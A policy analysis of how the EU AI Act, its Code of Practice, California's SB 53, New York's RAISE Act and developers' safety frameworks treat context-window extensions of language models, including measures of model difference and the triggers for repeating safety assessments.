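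The preferred measure in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad domains: attention, understanding and composing language, learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The method grades test questions by how much they demand of each ability. Because a level summarises performance across many questions of known difficulty, it should also help predict how the model will do on unfamiliar tasks.

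The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences, known as the L1 norm:

distance = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest of the four differences, which would detect one big change but miss several moderate ones.

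They choose the L1 norm partly because distances add up over successive modifications, as long as each capability keeps moving in the same direction. If one extension raises comprehension by 3 points and the next raises it by 4, the distance between the first model and the final one is 7. This would help with the four-step extension, because a regulator could compare those two models and ignore how the company divided the work. The total no longer equals the sum of the steps if a later step reverses an earlier one. If an extension lowers reasoning by 3 points and a repair stage restores them, each step measures 3 but the distance between the first and final models is zero, which seems right for a test of what the finished model can do.

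### Measuring agreement on individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues' other measure detects this with multiple-choice tests. It is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probability agreement, and comes from a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues. The formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

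The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions.

The expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models that are equally good at the test. If p and q are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, it is:

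expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (k − 1)

The first part covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. Without this correction, two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models would show, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

A one-point drop in accuracy on MMLU's 14,000 questions can come from 140 new errors alone, or from 1,000 new errors and 860 newly correct answers. CAPA distinguishes between these cases. Suppose accuracy falls from 65% to 64% on four-option questions, all other answers stay the same and, for simplicity, each model is certain of the answer it picks. The expected agreement is 0.458 in both cases. The observed agreement is 0.990 in the first case, which gives a CAPA of 0.98, and 0.867 in the second, which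 gives a CAPA of 0.75.

When a tester calculates CAPA from the full probabilities, an unsure model can score low against itself. If a model gives the correct option 70% and each of the other three 10% on every question, its observed and expected agreement with itself are both 0.52, so its CAPA is zero. A regulator who treated any low score as a sign of a new model would wrongly classify an unchanged model as new. The tester should first compare the base model with itself and use that score as the reference point. Assigning all the probability to the chosen answer mostly avoids the problem, but Goel and colleagues found that this version predicted the models' later behaviour less well.

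Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. CAPA depends more on the choice of test, and covering everything would take an enormous number of questions. They suggest using CAPA for changes in a particular domain. CAPA can also miss an important improvement. If a modified model improves a lot on the hardest questions but answers the rest as before, CAPA may stay high while the capability level rises.

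Neither measure covers the whole legal test, which also includes systemic risk. A model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, for instance if it starts refusing fewer harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work.

### The same two models, tested short and long

Suppose a tester applies the profile method to the invented base and extended models, with 100 questions in each of the four domains. To keep the arithmetic simple, a model's level in a domain is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The scores are made up.

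In the first version, every question fits into 2,000 tokens. In the second, half the questions in each domain are about documents of 100,000 tokens. These documents don't fit in the base model's 8,192-token window, so it scores zero on those questions. The extended model gets 50%, 56%, 44% and 40% of them right in the four domains.

| Domain | Base, short only | Extended, short only | Base, half long | Extended, half long |
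|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 68 | 68 | 34 | 59 |
| Comprehension and expression | 76 | 74 | 38 | 65 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 62 | 62 | 31 | 53 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 58 | 56 | 29 | 48 |

On short questions the differences are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the distance is 4 out of a possible 400. Random variation could easily produce a gap that small. When half the questions are long, the differences are 25, 27, 22 and 19, so the distance is 93.

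The models are the same in both versions, so the distance depends heavily on the tester's choice of questions. It would be about 15 if a tenth of the questions were long and 190 if all of them were. A regulator who set a threshold of 50 would declare the extended model new in the second case but not in the first.

The distance also depends on how the base model is scored. If the tester cuts each long document to fit the window, and the base model guesses and gets a quarter of the long questions right, the distance in the half-long version drops from 93 to 43. Letting the base model search the document would probably reduce it further. Excluding every question that one of the models couldn't read would bring the distance back to 4.

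Leaving out the long questions would be the worst choice, because they test what the developer set out to change. A single average over all lengths isn't much better, because someone has to decide how much each length should count. A tester could instead report a separate distance for each range of lengths, such as 4 points up to 8,000 tokens and 190 points at 100,000. That would show that the model's behaviour had barely changed on short text but had changed a lot on long text.

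CAPA has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues used benchmarks such as MMLU and Big-Bench Hard, whose questions fit easily in the base model's window, so an extended model could agree almost perfectly with its base on all of them. Testers could adapt CAPA by writing multiple-choice questions about long documents, but they would still have to decide what to give the base model as input.

### Why the study sets no threshold

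Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to say how large a distance makes a model new. They regard this as a policy and legal choice that may also require data they don't have on how many modified models each threshold would affect. They insist only that some threshold is necessary, since even an unchanged model can give different answers from one run to the next.

This is reasonable, because no measurement can show how much change the law should tolerate. But it limits the study's use to a regulator, because the profile method produces a number without settling whether the model counts as new. The Commission's criterion does settle that, though its answer may be wrong. The number would still be useful as evidence in a dispute. A company accused of making a significant change could show that the distance was small at every length, including the new ones.

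### Cheaper proxies and how to check them

Full testing takes work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, easier measurements that might predict the change in behaviour. They list the modification's monetary cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and the "strength" of the alteration. The measure of strength depends on the method, and for fine-tuning it could be the size of the weight updates or the number of parameters changed. A regulator could measure each proxy in absolute terms or relative to the original model. The one-third criterion is a relative proxy.

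They don't think any proxy works for all modifications. LoRA, for example, changes a model with less compute than full fine-tuning does, so the same amount of compute can mean different amounts of change. The direction matters as well, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. They therefore propose an experiment for each common type of alteration:

1. Choose the measurements that describe the alteration.
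2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each original and modified model's capability profiles.
5. If the measurements predict this distance well enough, convert the chosen behavioural threshold into a threshold for the proxy.

The proposal's example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Researchers would reduce the weights of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and test whether the number of bits predicts how much the profile changes. The proposal does not include results.

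For context extension, the measurements could be the scale factor, the number of extension tokens, the compute share and the proportion of long documents. The tests would have to include long texts, or there would be hardly any change to predict. Published results suggest that compute share would predict these changes poorly. In Fu and colleagues' runs, nearly all the gain in needle accuracy came within the first billion tokens, so a threshold separating small changes from large ones would have to be below a billion tokens, or well under 1% of the compute. In OlmPool, equal extensions produced very unequal results, which suggests that even a well-chosen threshold would work for some architectures and not for others.

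Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that anyone could soon guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. This weakens the idea that small modifications are safe to leave to the original provider because it can foresee them. Extending its own model once and testing the result doesn't let a provider put a firm limit on what other people's extensions will do.

### Where rescaling without training fits

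Pacchiardi and colleagues sort alterations into three groups. Changes to the storage format, the chips or the calculation method can't affect behaviour as long as the results are identical. Prompts, tools, sampling methods and adjustments to a model's internal activations affect what a system does, but the researchers don't count them as modifying the model. Fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and quantisation do modify the model. Position rescaling isn't on this last list, which the researchers say is incomplete.

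Like adjusting activations, rescaling leaves the weights alone, so one could put it in the middle group. It doesn't belong with changes of chip or file format, since it changes the model's output, and it isn't fine-tuning, since it involves no training. Hacker and Holweg place changes of settings, such as the one that controls how random a model's answers are, near the bottom of their scale of customisation. The RoPE base is also a setting, but it affects the calculations in every layer that lead to the token probabilities, whereas the randomness setting only affects how the program picks a token from those probabilities.

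Quantisation is the closest match to rescaling. In the study's table of proxies, only the strength of the alteration applies to quantisation, while cost, compute and data do not. The same is true of rescaling, where the obvious measure of strength is the scale factor. A regulator could test whether a factor of 2, 4 or 8 predicts the change in behaviour, as the study proposes for quantisation to 8, 6 or 4 bits.

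The comparison with quantisation is imperfect because rescaling can make a model better at long texts and slightly worse at short ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect quantisation to make a model worse, so a regulator would mainly be checking for damage. Rescaling also seems to contradict their rule that adding skills is much harder than removing them, although it may only give access to a skill the weights already contained.

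With dynamic scaling, the edit counts as an alteration of the model only for texts longer than the old window. For texts that fit within the old window, it is like moving the model to different chips.

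## Keeping one model but repeating its safety assessment

The law can treat the base and extended models as one model and still require the provider to update its documents, or repeat its safety assessment, when the model changes enough. The EU does this for changes that providers make to their own models.

### The lifecycle rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. If the provider, or a contractor working on its behalf, later modifies the model, it still counts as the same model, whether the change comes before or after release.

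This lifecycle rule sets no upper limit on compute. The extended Llama 2 would still count as the same model because Meta did the work itself, though an outside company that did the same work might have become the provider under the one-third criterion. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) mentions one exception for the original provider, a new large pretraining run. An extension phase that used twice the original compute might count as such a run, but the guidelines give no figure.

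There is some reason to treat a provider that extends its own model differently from an outsider that extends it. The provider already has duties towards the model, so it is answerable for the extended version whether or not the law counts that version as new. An outsider has no such duties until the law makes it a provider.

It isn't always clear who counts as the modifier. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model online without giving them the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. A customer who used such a service to train a model on long documents might therefore not count as a downstream modifier.

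The Commission considered a stricter rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that, under the consultation draft, a provider's changes to its own model could create a new one. Clifford Chance reports that earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to original providers too. Under that version, Meta's extension of Llama 2 might have produced a new model.

The European Commission explains in its FAQ why it chose the broader rule. Developers constantly make small changes to released models, and sometimes large ones that they market under a new name. The Commission says it is currently hard to draw a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, so "for now" it treats all versions that one provider derives from one pretraining run as the same model. It admits that outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell whether a release is a new model.

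The rule also affects deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission says this grace period can cover a version released today. This is a weakness in the rule until the grace period ends, because a provider could extend the context window of an early 2025 model to a million tokens in December 2026 and still have eight months before the duties applied.

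#### Whether the guidelines changed in 2026

There is no good evidence that the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update gives two dates for them, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes no change in content. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's 18 July 2026 is probably this date with the wrong year.

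The guidelines' paragraph numbers are unreliable, so section numbers are safer to cite. In the text the Commission approved in July 2025, the one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, but a later paragraph refers to it as paragraph 60. The lifecycle rule is in section 2.2, and the rules for downstream modifiers are in section 3.2.

### The duties that continue

If a model still counts as the same model after each change, its provider's duties continue. The table lists these duties and what a context extension would add to each.

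| Duty | What an extension adds |
|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | The new maximum input and the further training |
| Copyright policy | The policy must cover the long documents used in the extension |
| Public summary of training content | An update, if the Commission's template calls for one |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risk, for the most powerful models only | Continuous assessment, with more thorough work before key decisions |

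Annex XII of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to tell companies that build on a model the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and gives context window length as an example. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's Code of Practice, available from IBF Solutions, has separate entries for the maximum input size of text, images, audio and video. A provider that raises the window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens therefore has to update at least one entry, however little compute the extension took.

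The hypothetical model is far too small for the Act to presume systemic risk, so its provider would have to update the documents but wouldn't have to assess systemic risk, either before or after the extension. If the provider released the model under a free and open-source licence that met the Act's conditions, it wouldn't need the documents either, but would still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

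An extension can also bring new duties, because a provider has to track its model's total training compute throughout the model's life. If an extension pushes the total past 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, even though it still counts as the same model. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass that threshold.

A longer window could affect a model's regulatory status even if the extension takes little compute. When a provider argues that a model above 10^25 FLOP isn't among the most advanced, the Commission wants to know the model's expected context length, among other things. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A model exempted from the stricter duties partly because of its short context window would arguably lose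 that exemption after a large extension.

### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

The main EU text on repeating safety tests is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign the code must show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

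Under the chapter, one model may have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the versions and explains why their risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more compute at run time. Capabilities are what the model can do, propensities are how it tends to behave, and affordances are roughly what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do.

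The measure doesn't mention context length, but a large extension fits it in several ways. The extended model can do tasks its base could not, and further training may have weakened its refusals. A full prompt also takes far more compute to process. Elsewhere, the chapter lists long-horizon planning and high-volume data processing among possible sources of systemic risk, and a longer window could help with both.

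Rescaling without training also fits Measure 7.6, because the measure depends on what changed rather than how much training the change took. The same reasoning might even apply when a company raises a product's cap on input length without changing the model, although a provider that had already tested the model at the higher length would have little left to assess.

#### What the provider has to do, and when

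An update requires a full risk assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish both the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. This is the most important provision for context extension, because extending a window is always a deliberate change. For other grounds, such as a serious incident, the provider gets a reasonable amount of time. The provider should normally send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, though the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim version.

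A provider doing a full assessment can keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For example, a provider that extends the context window of a model with systemic risk from 200,000 tokens to a million could probably keep its analysis of who might misuse the model and its evidence that the model has dangerous knowledge. If the weights changed, it should repeat a sample of the short-prompt refusal tests. It would also need new tests for harmful tasks that take more than 200,000 tokens.

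Providers must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose themselves, and these tests could catch extensions that a provider considers too small to require an update. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute at run time and affordances. A provider could easily add a doubling of the context window to that list.

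The other is a deadline, which has no equivalent in the one-third criterion. A provider has to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. If a company extended the context window in four small steps and called each one immaterial, the six-month report should still cover their combined effect.

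### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This requirement also applies regardless of whether the modified version counts as a new model.

The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so compute used to extend the context window would count. The invented model's total is about 1/120 of the law's threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B's is less than half.

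The basic report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Context length isn't on the list, so a developer could extend the window fivefold and republish the report almost unchanged. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

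SB 53 does not define how much modification is substantial. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, including an explanation of how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could write that doubling the context window always counts, or it could leave out context length entirely. Either way, it has to follow what it wrote, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. Developers therefore set their own standard, but they do so publicly and before they know which releases it will affect.

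As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and has the same trigger of a new or substantially modified model. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may eventually develop a view of what "substantially" means. There is a strong argument that a context extension is a substantial modification if it makes harmful long tasks newly feasible, but neither state's law settles the question yet.

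### What developers' own frameworks react to

Large developers had published rules for retesting before these laws existed. The rules rely on different combinations of compute, elapsed time and capability, and a longer context window would trigger some of them much more easily than others.

| Framework | What triggers a new evaluation | Would a typical extension trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 version | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Not by compute, but eventually by time |
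| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 version | An aim of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Not by compute, but fairly soon by time |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | New frontier models, unexpectedly large gains from smaller updates, and changes in deployment that make the old report inapplicable | Probably, if the developer judges the change significant |

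The compute triggers do not work for this purpose. An extension phase that uses 0.19% of training compute multiplies the total by 1.0019, and even Meta's extension of Llama 3.1 405B multiplied it by at most 1.08. Effective compute also includes improvements in methods, so the true multiple could be a little higher, but there is no evidence that it would approach four. The triggers were meant to catch the next generation of models, and they are reasonable for that.

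Testing a model on a fixed schedule will eventually cover a context extension, but the schedule isn't tied to when the extension happens. If the developer extends the window a week after a round of tests, users could have the longer window for months before the next round. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 to rely more on regular risk reports, which have the same limitation unless a release also triggers a report.

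OpenAI's trigger fits context extension best, because it depends on whether the old report still applies to the model as people will use it. Tests of up to 200,000 tokens provide little evidence about inputs of a million. But this trigger leaves the most to the developer's judgement, whereas anyone with the training records can check whether compute has risen fourfold.

### Names and retesting

A model's name doesn't show whether the developer retested it. In August 2025 Anthropic raised the context window of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million in a trial for some programmers. The name stayed the same, and programmers turned on the longer window with a setting in their requests. Anthropic's announcement covered uses, prices and availability, and reported no new safety tests. The company may have run some internally, or tested the model at a million tokens before its release in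 May.

The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began ten days before Sonnet 4's longer window was released. Because Sonnet 4 was already on the market, under the lifecycle rule the longer window counted as part of an older model, which had a grace period until August 2027.

In January 2025, Alibaba had instead released separate long-context models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a 14-billion-parameter counterpart, alongside the ordinary versions, which had windows of 128,000 tokens. It trained the new models on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, then extended their windows to a million tokens using a method that required no further training. Alibaba's technical report compared the new and ordinary models on standard short benchmarks and tested the new ones on retrieval and long documents. This was much more retesting than Anthropic described, but it measured ability, and the report had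 no comparable set of safety tests.

In EU terms, the two versions of Qwen2.5 would count as one model despite their different names, because Alibaba built both from the same pretraining run. A separate name still helps people who build on the model. Companies that have tested their products with the ordinary Qwen2.5 can keep using it and try the long version when they're ready. If a provider replaces a model without changing the name, its customers may not notice.

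CERRE describes how this can go wrong in a hospital. One program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and other programs use its score to suggest drug doses and set alarm thresholds. Its maker recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate. But the other programs now receive scores unlike those they were tested with, so they may perform worse even though they are unchanged. An extension phase could similarly harm products built on a language model if it slightly changes the model's answers to short questions. A version number with a dated list of changes would solve most of this problem. The Code of Practice requires both in updated Model Reports, but these reports go to the AI Office, not to customers.

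### Whether "material" is clear enough

The best argument for keeping one model and repeating its assessment is that the provider can keep the evidence that still applies and test the rest. The old evidence still holds for most of what the base model knew, but not for long inputs. Declaring the extended model new would suggest that none of that evidence holds, while declaring it the same and requiring nothing further would suggest that all of it does. Reassessment also doesn't require a general threshold for how different two models have to be to count as separate models.

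The obvious objection is that the Code doesn't define "material", although its glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art". California likewise leaves developers to interpret "substantially". In the made-up test scores for the invented models, the extended model differed from its base by 4 points on short questions and 190 on long ones. A provider that looked mainly at the short questions could call the change immaterial in good faith. It could also argue that the extension fell within its safety margin, since the Code calls for a margin that leaves room for capability improvements after an assessment.

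A more serious problem is that the developer makes this judgement itself, usually just before a release it wants to make. The Code provides some checks. The AI Office sees Model Reports with no redactions except those required by national security law. It also sees at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Providers must also give outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, which after an extension would often be the long-context one. But these checks work poorly when a provider decides not to update. If it concludes that an extension is immaterial, the AI Office may receive nothing about it until the next six-month report. The public may see even less, because the Code requires published summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

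Enforcement is likely to be gentle at first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. This may suit a vague standard, since the AI Office and each company can work out what counts as material case by case. But outsiders won't learn much from private discussions, and a small company that wasn't part of them could reasonably complain that it had no way of knowing the standard.

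The approach also depends on a provider having made the change. An outsider who stays below the one-third criterion has no duty to reassess the extended model, and Orrick warns that the Act's transparency aim could fail if nobody in the chain updates the documents. For models with systemic risk, the original provider has some reason to test a long-context version of its own before releasing the weights, because the Code calls for safeguards that take the release strategy into account and withstand hostile fine-tuning.

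Providers could remove much of the vagueness about length without any change in the rules. A Model Report already has to list the conditions under which its justification would stop holding. A provider could write that it tested the model on inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and that the justification doesn't cover longer ones. Any later release with a longer window would then meet one of those conditions, which is the first example of grounds for an update in Measure 7.6, so there would be no need to argue about whether the change was material.

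Providers might set the limit too generously. CERRE notes a similar incentive for high-risk systems, where the provider chooses how broadly to define the original assessment and so influences how much reassessment later changes will need. A provider could claim that its assessment covered any window up to 10 million tokens even though it had run nearly all its tests on short prompts. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for results at the longest length claimed.
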